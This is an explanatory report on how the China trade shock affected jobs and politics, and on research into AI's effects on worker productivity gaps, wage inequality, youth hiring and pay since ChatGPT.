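The 2021 results show lasting joblessness and the 2025 results show a jobs recovery, mostly because the first use the share of adults who are employed and the second use the number of jobs. If a town goes from 700 jobs for 1,000 adults to 740 jobs for 1,100 adults, it gains jobs while its employment rate falls from 70 to 67 percent. The newer records also show more people staying in or moving to exposed areas, whereas the earlier estimates showed modest departures. In either case, a recovery in the number of local jobs is little evidence of how the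 people who lost the old ones fared.

### Did the country as a whole lose?

Trade with China also brought benefits that comparisons between places cannot measure. Suppose cheap imports raise real incomes by 1 percent everywhere, while competition lowers them by 3 percent in factory towns. Comparing factory towns with other places would show a gap of 3 percent. But the factory towns are only 2 percent worse off than before, and everyone else is 1 percent better off. If laid-off workers' lower spending had instead reduced incomes nationwide, the same comparison would have understated the harm.

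Export jobs offset part of the loss. When Autor and colleagues subtracted US exports to China from imports, the estimated effect on factory employment shrank by a quarter. Other countries did better than the United States because they sold more to China. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs, according to studies that Autor and colleagues reviewed in 2025. Japanese areas whose industries faced large increases in Chinese imports gained jobs, partly because local firms could buy cheaper parts.

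Economic models generally find that the United States gained a little overall from trade with China. Gordon Hanson told the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, that nothing in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* challenged the view that free trade raises national output. But the paper's calculations suggest that average real incomes fell in many areas, even after a generous allowance for cheaper goods. *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary from the Stanford research center SCCEI, puts the share of Americans with net losses at 6.3 percent. The underlying calculation uses averages for whole areas, so it can miss people who lost income in areas that gained.

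Trade with China made the country richer overall. That gain does not explain what happened in politics, because people vote where they live and the winners did not compensate the losers.

### From lost jobs to votes

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, used the same kind of exposure measure to study American politics from 2000 to 2016. Political polarization means movement away from the center toward both left and right, and is distinct from wage polarization. The researchers matched local labor markets to congressional districts by dividing the country into 3,772 pieces, each the part of a county within one district. They compared places at the 75th percentile of exposure with places at the 25th.

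| Outcome | Period | Extra change in the more exposed place | Significant at the 5 percent level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout of registered voters in congressional elections | 2002–2010 | +2.6 points | Yes |
| Fox News's share of the audience of three cable news channels | 2004–2012 | +5.2 points | Barely |
| Campaign money from left-leaning donors | 2002–2010 | +35% | Yes |
| Campaign money from right-leaning donors | 2002–2010 | +23% | No |
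| Chance of electing a Republican to the House | 2002–2010 | +11.8 points | Barely |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican to the House | 2002–2016 | +13.2 points | No |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2008 | +0.9 points | No |

Several of these results fall just short of significance at the 5 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce estimates at least that large slightly more than one time in 20. Autor and colleagues describe their findings as "strong though not definitive evidence" of political realignment.

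The Republican share of the House vote did not rise in exposed districts overall and, if anything, fell slightly. Republicans still won more seats, apparently because they gained votes in close races while Democrats gained votes in districts already safe for one party. Moderate Democrats lost the most ground. Exposure helped conservative Republicans in counties with a non-Hispanic White majority and liberal Democrats in the much smaller number of other counties.

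The same economic loss may have opposite political effects because different groups compete for scarcer public money and turn to different parties to defend their share. Another possible explanation is that economic losses strengthen people's identification with a national, racial or ethnic group. In one model, people who lose from globalization become more protectionist and demand less redistribution because they come to see politics as a conflict over culture instead of class. Autor and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right. If the second is right, workers harmed by AI might not vote to tax its owners.

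By contrast, Yi Che and colleagues found that greater exposure to Chinese imports helped Democrats in congressional elections and hurt Republican presidential candidates between 1992 and 2008. Autor and colleagues argue that the presidential result covers an earlier period and combines elections with and without a sitting president on the ballot. This may explain the disagreement, but it also means that which party appears to benefit depends on the years and candidates researchers choose.

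European politics moved in a similar direction. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig compared British regions and found that those more exposed to Chinese imports voted more strongly to leave the European Union. They also linked import competition to economic nationalism across western Europe. Other researchers found that the far right gained more in French and German regions that were more exposed to trade with low-wage countries. Regional comparisons cannot show whether the people who lost work were the ones who changed their votes. Their neighbors may have reacted to empty shops or poorer public services.

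### How long trade policy took to change

Members of Congress began to respond to the China Shock before voters replaced many of them. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found that members from exposed districts became more likely to support protectionist trade bills. The effect was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts, and about twice as large in competitive ones. Up to the Congress elected in 2008, exposed districts were no more likely than others to vote out their representatives, which suggests that members adjusted their votes on trade to keep their seats.

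Those extra votes did not change the overall direction of policy. The Republican advantage in exposed districts appeared only in 2010. President Donald Trump imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, about 17 years after China joined the World Trade Organization and eight years after the shock peaked. He used existing presidential powers, so the new conservatives in the House did not need to pass a law.

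Whether the shock caused the tariffs depends largely on whether it decided the 2016 election. Autor and colleagues calculated that if Chinese competition had grown half as much from 2000 to 2014, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency. The calculation assumes that the shock affected the election only through local vote shares and that everything else, including the candidates, would have been the same. Candidates from both parties blamed China for economic problems that year, so trade policy might have become more protectionist under Clinton too. The shock probably contributed to the change in policy, but the evidence is weaker than the evidence that it reduced employment.

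The policy also did little for the people whose losses helped bring it about. Research that Autor and colleagues reviewed in 2025 suggests that tariffs are ineffective against regional joblessness. So voters can change a government's decisions without getting back what they lost.

### How similar is AI?

The China Shock did lasting damage partly because it was concentrated in particular towns. Much of the work that AI can do takes place in offices, which nearly every city has. An office worker who loses a job in Chicago has many other employers nearby, and the city's restaurants do not depend on one industry. A town that relies on call centers might be more like Hickory. Local damage can also last without foreign competition. Autor and colleagues found in 2021 that employment rates in US coal regions were still low more than 25 years after the industry began to decline.

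People who lose office jobs to AI would also tend to have more education than the factory workers who lost jobs to imports. College-educated workers are generally more willing to move for work, and exposed areas with more of them recovered better. This is reason for some optimism, but a degree helped partly because growing industries wanted graduates. If AI reduces hiring in those industries at the same time, an accountant who loses a job may struggle to find another at a law firm or software company.

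AI's wider spread would also make its effects harder to measure. When every city is similarly exposed, comparing cities will reveal little, even if the national effect is large. Researchers lack a good equivalent of Chinese exports to other rich countries, because the same AI systems reach most rich countries at about the same time. They have to rely more on comparisons between occupations, employers or age groups, and people can change occupations or employers more easily than a furniture town can change its industry.

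The political response to AI could also differ. Autor and colleagues suggest that trade had such strong political effects because it harmed an identifiable group in particular places, while earlier technologies affected both rich cities and factory towns. Workers displaced by AI may be too scattered to decide many local elections, though they could still matter in national ones. Trade also gave voters a foreign competitor to blame and a familiar remedy, tariffs. American voters who lose work to AI would mostly be dealing with American companies, and would have no equally obvious policy to demand. If they took as long to change policy as voters did after the China Shock, AI companies would already have made many of the important decisions.

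## Does AI narrow the gaps between workers?

The China Shock increased inequality mainly by putting less educated people out of work. AI may do the same, but unlike imports, it can also help less skilled people do work that used to require more skill. Economists began testing this soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In most of their experiments, the weakest workers improved the most. It is much less clear whether their pay will catch up, because the experiments mostly measured how well people worked rather than what they earned.

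### Weaker workers usually gain most

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer support agents while their employer introduced an assistant, built on an early GPT model, that suggested what to say to customers. Some agents got it earlier than others, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger's review of these experiments, puts the gain for less experienced agents at about 30 percent. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant may have passed the best agents' methods on to the others, who also seem to have learned from it.

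Two other experiments from 2023 had similar results among office professionals. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave college graduates writing tasks and let some of them use ChatGPT. ChatGPT improved the quality of their work by 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out people's scores are), and those who had scored lower at first gained more. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. According to Lichtinger, quality rose by about 43 percent among the weaker consultants and 17 percent among those in the top half. Zheyuan Kevin Cui and colleagues later ran three field experiments with software developers, and AI narrowed the gap between them too.

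The 2023 results are now mostly out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The models of that time were better than novices at many tasks but worse than experts, so novices had more to gain from them. The studies also compared people in the same occupation, whom employers had already selected for similar abilities, so the results are a poor guide to the gap between people with and without degrees.

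In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave the same business problem to 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 with very different levels of education. The more educated group outscored the less educated group by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139, about a quarter as much, with it. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical less educated participant would have beaten about 29 percent of the more educated group without AI and about 44 percent with it. But an education gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI, so the tool seems to have improved what people could produce with it more than what they could do themselves.

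A gap can also close because the best workers get worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave about half of them, chosen at random, an assistant built on its Qwen models. Agents with access identified customers' problems 7.9 percent faster and got slightly better ratings, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

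The lowest-rated agents improved most. Among the top fifth, more customers came back and ratings fell, so some of these agents would have earned less if Alibaba had paid by customer rating. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and the best ones took longer to return to each conversation when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted routines that had worked well.

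### Sometimes the strong pull further ahead

In other experiments, AI widened the gap. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser. The stronger entrepreneurs benefited, while some of the weaker ones did worse than they would have without it. This result is especially important because a business owner's income depends directly on how well the business does. A. Roldán-Monés found that AI helped the stronger students more in a university debating competition, and Alex Kim and colleagues found something similar in investment analysis. Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported the same for materials scientists in a widely covered paper, but MIT disowned it in 2025.

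Of ten experiments reviewed in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026), seven found that AI narrowed differences in workers' output and three found that it widened them. A popular explanation is that AI helps weak performers more on simple tasks and strong performers more on complex ones. Benzell and Myers instead propose a model in which the same technology can first narrow a gap and then widen it. In their model, the outcome depends on how good the AI is compared with each worker, and on whether people who are good at one part of a job are also good at the rest.

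Suppose two analysts do the same job, which consists of research and writing. The stronger analyst has a skill of 9 at both tasks, and the weaker one has a skill of 4. Each analyst's output is the square root of the product of their two skills, so poor writing holds back good research. The stronger analyst produces 9 units and the weaker one 4. Then an AI system becomes available that can do research but not writing. Each analyst hands over the research once the system is better at it than they are.

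| AI's research ability | Stronger analyst's output | Weaker analyst's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1.50 |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1.50 |
| 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 1.50 |

While the AI's ability is between 4 and 9, only the weaker analyst uses it, and the gap between them shrinks. Above 9, both use it, so their research is equally good and they differ only in their writing. Better research is worth more to someone who can write it up well, so the gap grows again. By the time the AI's ability reaches 36, the gap is larger than it was before the AI arrived.

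How much this matters depends on the measure. Benzell and Myers use the difference in output, but economists usually compare wages by their ratio. In the example, the ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.5 and stays there. It would rise again if good research were a poorer substitute for good writing. The square-root formula implies an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the two tasks, but with an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio would be about 1.6 when the AI's research ability reached 9 and 2.0 when it reached 36. The early narrowing is therefore a safer prediction than the later widening.

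The example also assumes that the better researcher is the better writer. Suppose instead that the stronger analyst has a skill of 16 in research and 4 in writing, while the weaker one has 1 and 9. They produce 8 and 3 units. An AI system that writes at a level of 9 does not help the weaker analyst, who already writes that well, but it raises the stronger analyst's output to 12. The gap widens immediately, from 5 units to 9.

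Across the workforce, people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Among 1,618 Americans, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between math and verbal scores on the SAT, a college admissions test. The correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. This may be why most experiments so far have found that AI narrows gaps between workers. Skills may be less closely linked within a single company, because a firm that hires people of similar overall ability will tend to employ some who are excellent at research but weak at writing, and some who are the reverse. AI might then widen gaps among colleagues while narrowing them in the country as a whole.

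Everyone in this model knows when the AI is better than they are, but real people often don't, and some of the consultants and entrepreneurs in the experiments did worse with AI than without it. Strong workers may be better at judging its advice. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models a related case in which using AI well takes expertise. Progress in AI can then increase wage inequality without automating anything, but the increase is smaller when more people have the expertise.

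If the AI system reached 25 at both research and writing, the two analysts would produce the same amount. But neither would add anything to what the AI did, so their employer would have little reason to keep paying them. Something like this may be happening on a small scale in customer service. When agents at Alibaba used the assistant's suggestions, they sent them unedited about three times as often as they edited them. Near-equal output can mean that AI has made weak workers better, or that who does the work matters less.

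### From performance to pay

Suppose a company needs 100 reports a week and employs ten writers. Five experienced writers produce 12 reports each and five novices produce 8. With AI, the experienced writers produce 14 and the novices 12, so the ratio between them falls from 1.5 to about 1.2. Together they could now write 130 reports, but if the company still needs only 100, eight writers are enough. If it dismisses two novices, they lose their whole wage even though they belong to the group that AI helped most. An experiment that gave all ten writers the tool and counted their reports would not measure that loss.

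If lower prices led customers to order 130 reports, all ten writers could keep their jobs, but the novices might still not earn more. Employers have to raise pay when workers could get better offers elsewhere, but AI would have made it easier for every employer to find someone who can write a decent report. Experienced writers could lose some of the extra pay they used to get for their skill. The pay gap would then narrow only because experienced writers earned less.

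Lichtinger points out that the experiments gave everyone the same task, while real workplaces divide tasks by seniority. A new lawyer drafts memos, and a partner develops legal strategy and looks after clients. If both drafted memos in an experiment, the new lawyer would probably gain more from AI. In a real law firm, the partner might hire fewer new lawyers and have AI draft the memos instead. Similarly, if AI makes well-paid office workers much more productive and barely affects cleaners, the gap between the two groups could widen even as the gaps among office workers narrow.

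On the other hand, AI may open up occupations that used to require long training. In the clinic, the bookkeeper might use AI to do financial analysis that the owner would previously have given only to someone with a degree. More people would then compete for well-paid work, which would hold down pay at the top and let others move into better-paid jobs. Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini modeled this easier entry alongside AI's effect on productivity, and found that the productivity gains tended to widen wage gaps while easier entry narrowed them.

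### Two models of the whole wage structure

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) combines these effects in a much more detailed model of the US labor market, with 19,530 tasks in 93 groups of occupations. Workers have five kinds of skill (manual, math, social, technical and verbal), learn on the job and can change occupation at a cost. In the model, AI can change a task in three ways. The figures are for a scenario of moderate AI progress.

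- **Augmentation** makes everyone more productive at the task. On average, AI saves 25 percent of the time that tasks take.
- **Automation** takes over 22 percent of tasks.
- **Simplification** lowers the skill that a person needs for the task. The most common change is a drop of one point on a seven-point scale.

Simplifying tasks helps the least qualified workers most. In the model, being *d* points less skilled than a task requires multiplies a worker's productivity by exp(−0.044 × d²). Being one point short lowers productivity by about 4 percent, and being two points short lowers it by about 16 percent. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, the worker who was two points short becomes 14 percent more productive. The worker who was one point short gains between 4 and 5 percent, and a fully qualified worker gains nothing.

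Althoff and Reichardt predict that moderate AI progress would reduce the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage by 24 percent. The ratio would fall by 13 percent with slow progress and 33 percent with rapid progress. Moderate progress would also raise average wages by 28 percent (21 and 24 percent in earlier versions of the paper). Wages would rise most at the bottom and hardly at all at the 99th percentile, so the gap between high and middle earners, which grew during the computer era, would shrink.

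Most of the rise in average wages comes from augmentation, which adds 22 percent, and automation, which adds 8 percent. Simplification reduces average wages by 3 percent because people learn less from easier work, but it accounts for the whole fall in inequality. Without it, inequality would rise slightly. When AI makes a job easier, more people can do it, so employment grows while average pay falls behind other occupations. Verbal skill loses the most value, and the model predicts large job losses among office clerks.

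Job advertisements provide some evidence that simplification is real. In occupations where Althoff and Reichardt expected more of it, the expertise that employers asked for showed no unusual trend before 2022 but had fallen 0.4 standard deviations by early 2026. This doesn't show that less skilled people got those jobs or that their pay rose. The estimates of how AI could change each task are weaker evidence because they come from language models, including the now dated GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, though the models' answers broadly agreed with human ratings and experimental results.

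The predicted rise in average wages is sensitive to the cost of adopting AI. Althoff and Reichardt also ran the model with this cost included, estimating it from surveys of AI use in 2024. It is highest for the workers who learn most slowly. The ratio between high and low wages still fell by 15 percent, but average wages rose by only 0.3 percent. Lower-paid workers' gains would then come largely at the expense of higher-paid workers. Adoption costs may well have fallen since 2024. A more serious limitation is that the model leaves out unemployment. It also leaves out income from capital.

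*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, by Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik, predicts wider gaps. Besides the workers whom AI can replace and those who help build it, the model includes a third group, such as nurses and managers, who do neither. Replaceable workers' pay falls with the price of AI. Demand for AI builders comes both from AI companies and from everyone else, so their pay rises faster than national income. The third group's pay grows in line with national income. While AI is spreading, the gap between builders and replaceable workers follows a simple formula:

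builders' wage ÷ replaceable workers' wage = (k × A)^(1/c)

Here *A* is the productivity of AI production, *c* is the share of AI's production cost that goes to the builders, and *k* is a constant that depends on *c*. If the builders receive half of the cost, the exponent is 2. A 73 percent rise in *A* then triples the ratio, because 1.73 squared is about 3.

With three groups of equal size and importance, that 73 percent rise is enough to take the economy from the point where AI first becomes worth using to the point where it has replaced all the replaceable workers outside the AI industry. If each group starts with an income of 100, the model gives these results:

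| Group | When AI becomes worth using | When replacement is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Workers AI can replace | 100 | 55 |
| Workers who neither build AI nor compete with it | 100 | 110 |
| Workers who build AI | 100 | 165 |
| Total income | 300 | 330 |

By the time the economy has grown by 10 percent, replaceable workers have lost 45 percent of their pay. All of them then work in the AI industry, for example checking and training AI systems, and their wages start to rise again with national income. If AI can also do that work, the ratio of other workers' wages to theirs keeps growing.

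These wage changes could amount to polarization in the strict sense, depending on who the replaceable workers are. Jackson and Kanik's examples include customer service agents, legal clerks, translators and people who write routine code, and many of those jobs pay middling wages. Retail workers are in the group whose pay keeps up with national income. If the groups divide this way, middle earners would lose ground to both the top and the bottom.

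The two models give different results because they differ on whether AI helps less skilled workers move into jobs that still need people. In both, AI can replace a person completely at some tasks. Workers in Althoff and Reichardt's model can then spend their time on the parts of the job that AI cannot do, or change occupation, and simplification opens better occupations to them. In Jackson and Kanik's model, replaceable workers can move into the AI industry, but they remain replaceable. They cannot become nurses or AI engineers, and AI never makes them better at their work.

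Jackson and Kanik acknowledge this possibility in their conclusion. If AI let less skilled people do skilled work, the skilled workers would be the replaceable ones. Pay gaps could then narrow in their model too, because the higher earners would be losing income.

The experiments do not show which assumption is better. Cruces and colleagues found that AI closed three-quarters of an education gap, but it may have done so either by making the problem simple enough for more people to solve or by solving most of it for them. Hiring data would help distinguish these explanations. If AI mainly simplifies work, employers in the affected occupations should hire more people without the usual qualifications, even as pay grows slowly. If it mainly replaces people, hiring and pay in those occupations should both weaken, and workers who leave should rarely move to better jobs.

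## What has happened to pay and hiring since ChatGPT?

By mid-2026, economists had enough payroll records, job advertisements and wage surveys to start measuring how AI had affected hiring and pay. Most compared occupations with high and low AI exposure before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Researchers mostly agree that employers have hired fewer beginners in occupations exposed to AI, but disagree about pay. Some find no effect, while others find that starting pay in the most exposed jobs has fallen more than 10 percent behind.

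### Fewer openings for beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of US firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

The study found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the group most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 percent in the other three. That left 89 young workers in exposed jobs for every 100 in 2022, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

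Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2 percent, because less exposed occupations grew. The 19 percent gap therefore does not mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. It opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because young people left those jobs faster than before. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has kept growing.

The shortfall was largest where people mostly use AI for automation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the type of use with records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In occupations where automation was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among the youngest workers was about 10 percentage points lower. Complementary use had no clear effect on their employment growth, and went with slightly faster growth among workers over 40.

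The 19 percent gap is probably too large for the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it fell only 2 points behind, which could be due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, perhaps partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The evidence of weaker hiring is therefore much stronger for young office workers than for young workers in general.

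Similar signs have appeared in France. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the country's central bank, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Terminations had also fallen, and total employment was no different at firms that used AI heavily than at other firms.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses Danish records to compare firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with similar firms that reported no use. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen about 11 percent further below its earlier growth path than employment at the other firms had. The whole gap came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time workers, which hired less rather than dismissing people. At the adopters, employment fell about 25 percent below trend in occupations exposed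 to AI, compared with 7 percent in other occupations.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, may have weakened hiring further. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) studied 34.8 million job advertisements from listed US companies. They measured each company's exposure to agents by how closely its share price moved with weekly growth in agent use. After Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent Claude Code in September 2025, companies one standard deviation more exposed had 4.7 percent lower growth in advertisements over the next six months. The decline was in junior and mid-level jobs, with no clear change for senior ones. However, share prices measure exposure only indirectly, and the study counted advertisements rather than hires.

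Hiring can weaken in some occupations without producing mass unemployment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Some people who would once have become programmers or analysts may be working in other occupations, where the number of young workers has grown.

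*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) finds no decline in US payrolls linked to AI through early 2026, either overall or across industries. One would expect this result if AI had no effect, but also if it were spreading slowly and affecting new hires first.

### Is pay falling?

The largest estimated losses come from Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*. They looked only at industries that rely on office work, such as information, finance and professional services. For each measure of pay, they compared a job at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with one at the 10th:

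- **Median pay of everyone in the occupation**, from a government survey, was 4.9 percent lower by 2025.
- **Pay in job advertisements** was 8.7 percent lower by 2026.
- **Starting pay** was 10.8 percent lower by 2026.

These falls are relative to less exposed jobs, so pay in an exposed job could still have risen. Azar and colleagues got the second and third figures from Revelio, a company that collects online résumés and job advertisements. Revelio estimates much of the starting pay from advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and a household survey. The 8.7 percent figure is easier to trust because it measures advertised pay, which employers state directly.

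By 2026, starting pay in highly exposed jobs was 7.5 percent lower for junior positions and 3.2 percent lower for mid-level ones, with no clear change for senior ones. "Junior" refers to rank, and the estimated loss was largest among people over 40 in junior positions, so the losses were not limited to new graduates.

The estimated effect on median pay depends heavily on the method used. Azar and colleagues' main estimate is an average fall of 4.6 percent between 2023 and 2025. It gives extra weight to some occupations to make the high- and low-exposure groups more alike. Without that adjustment, the estimated fall is only about 1.3 percent. Every version they tried shows a fall, but the government survey alone is not enough to establish whether it was large.

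Other researchers find little or no change in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw only small differences in base salaries at ADP's clients, but base salaries exclude bonuses and shares, which matter in many exposed jobs. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis compared 205 US occupations and found no link, on average, between AI exposure and wage growth since late 2022.

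*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. It ruled out effects on earnings larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. The survey covered 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, according to a summary of the same name by the research institute RFBerlin. The effect was close to zero even among people who saved more than an hour on each day they used a chatbot. Most users spent the saved time on other parts of their job.

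The exception was people who changed occupation. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers', and chatbot users were slightly more likely to switch, often into computer support or clerical work. These jobs require no formal credentials, so this is some evidence that AI can help people get better jobs. But people often change occupation for higher pay even without AI. Too few people switched to raise average earnings.

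A widely reported estimate from the investment company Apollo Global Management deserves less weight. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in highly exposed occupations, 10.7 percent among the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 percent among service workers. They found no effect on employment and suggested that firms were keeping AI's gains by holding down wages. But only 11 of their 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage, so the figure for service workers can rest on only a handful of occupations. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute found the sample too small to be convincing.

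### What if workers have fewer places to go?

Wages can fall without layoffs if workers find it harder to leave. An employer can pay workers less than their output is worth when they have few other offers. Economists call this wage-setting power monopsony. An employer has it even in a city with many firms, as long as a small pay cut would not drive everyone away.

Suppose each worker adds *p* dollars to a firm's revenue and earns a wage *w*, and *L* people work there. The firm's profit is (*p* − *w*) × *L*. Raising the wage by a dollar costs the firm *L* dollars, because everyone gets the raise. It also attracts or keeps some number of extra workers, *n*, each of whom brings in *p* − *w*. The most profitable wage is the one at which the cost and the gain are equal, so that (*p* − *w*) × *n* = *L*. Dividing both sides by *w* × *n* gives

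(p − w)/w = L/(w × n) = 1/e

When the firm raises pay by 1 percent, its workforce grows by *e* percent. The left side is the gap between output and pay, as a share of pay. If workers respond strongly to wages, *e* is large and the gap is small.

Economists rarely observe *e*, but they can estimate how pay affects departures. Azar and colleagues put this separation elasticity at −2.27 on average, meaning that a 1 percent raise reduces departures by 2.27 percent. In a standard model of a stable workforce, higher pay attracts new workers as strongly as it keeps existing ones, so *e* is twice as large, or 4.54. The gap is then 1/4.54, or 22 percent of pay. An office worker who adds $61,000 a year to revenue would earn about $50,000. If departures became less sensitive to pay, the same worker would earn less for the same output:

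| Fall in departures when pay rises by 1 percent | Gap between output and pay, as a share of pay | Pay of a worker who adds $61,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.27% | 22% | $50,000 |
| 1.50% | 33% | $45,750 |
| 1.00% | 50% | $40,700 |

Only the first row uses an estimated elasticity. The others show what would happen if it fell.

Workers in exposed jobs do seem to have fewer options. Azar and colleagues found that the share of workers moving straight to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points more in highly exposed jobs than in less exposed ones, which is more than a quarter of its level before ChatGPT. The share leaving for long spells without work did not clearly change. People stayed in their jobs, and employers have little reason to offer raises to workers who aren't looking elsewhere.

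The separation elasticity also moved toward zero, from −5.16 to −2.95 in the most exposed fifth of Azar and colleagues' sample. That raises the implied gap from 9.7 to 17.0 percent of pay. They emphasize that this is a 75 percent increase, compared with 38 percent in the least exposed fifth. But the least exposed fifth started with a much larger gap, which rose from 26.7 to 36.9 percent. For workers whose output stayed the same, the formula implies a pay cut of about 6 percent in the most exposed fifth and 7 percent in the least exposed.

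Greater wage-setting power cannot by itself explain why pay in exposed jobs fell behind. Employers seem to have gained power over office workers generally, perhaps because hiring slowed across the US economy after 2022. The additional loss in exposed jobs may come from weaker demand for what those workers do. Azar and colleagues call their calculation illustrative and acknowledge that weaker demand could also explain why workers have fewer offers.

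### Is AI the cause?

ChatGPT's effect on young office workers is hard for researchers to isolate because three other changes around the time of its release could have hurt them. The US central bank had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, technology companies were about to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and many offices had moved to remote work.

**Interest rates** are the least convincing alternative. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this sensitivity, the employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations hardly changed, at about 18 percentage points. Their measure comes from earlier rate increases, which mostly affected goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the harm to office work. But the gap kept widening after rates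 stopped rising and began to fall. It also remained when the researchers excluded technology firms or computer occupations.

**Remote work** is harder to dismiss. Beginners may learn less when their colleagues are at home, which would make employers less keen to hire them. Adjusting for remote work reduced the gap in the ADP data only from 18 to 15 points. But Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026. Remote work probably explains some of the weakness in hiring, but it does not explain the fall in pay that Azar and colleagues found, which changed little when they adjusted for it.

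Adjusting for **education** changes the result most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap fell to 9 points. In their other sample, which follows firms from 2021 instead of 2018, the gap fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. This could mean that something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt occupations that employ graduates, or that AI hurts these occupations because it is good at what people learn in college. If AI is the cause, the adjustment removes part of the effect they were trying to measure.

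Some of the decline also came too early for generative AI to have caused it. In the ADP records, young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office jobs survived the first lockdowns better. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 reversed the pandemic gain, mostly by November 2022, and the other 17 came later and left them well below where they had started. Earlier trends are less of a problem for the evidence on pay, since Azar and colleagues found no clear difference in wage trends between more and less exposed jobs from 2018 to 2022.

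Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't seems to be a better test. Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that the firms adopting chatbots were not responsible for the fall in early-career jobs in exposed Danish occupations. Using later data, Bonin and colleagues linked adoption to weaker hiring, but only at smaller firms. They associated only about a quarter of the job losses in Denmark's AI-exposed industries with adoption, and they did not claim that AI caused those losses. A firm that plans to shrink may adopt AI as part of the plan.

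Borri and colleagues found no link between exposure to agents and growth in job advertisements before the release of Claude Code 2.0, and a negative link in every month afterward. The pandemic and the 2022 interest rate increases were long past by then, so they are less likely to explain the change. But investors may have marked down companies that were already likely to cut jobs, so these results don't prove that agents caused the change either.

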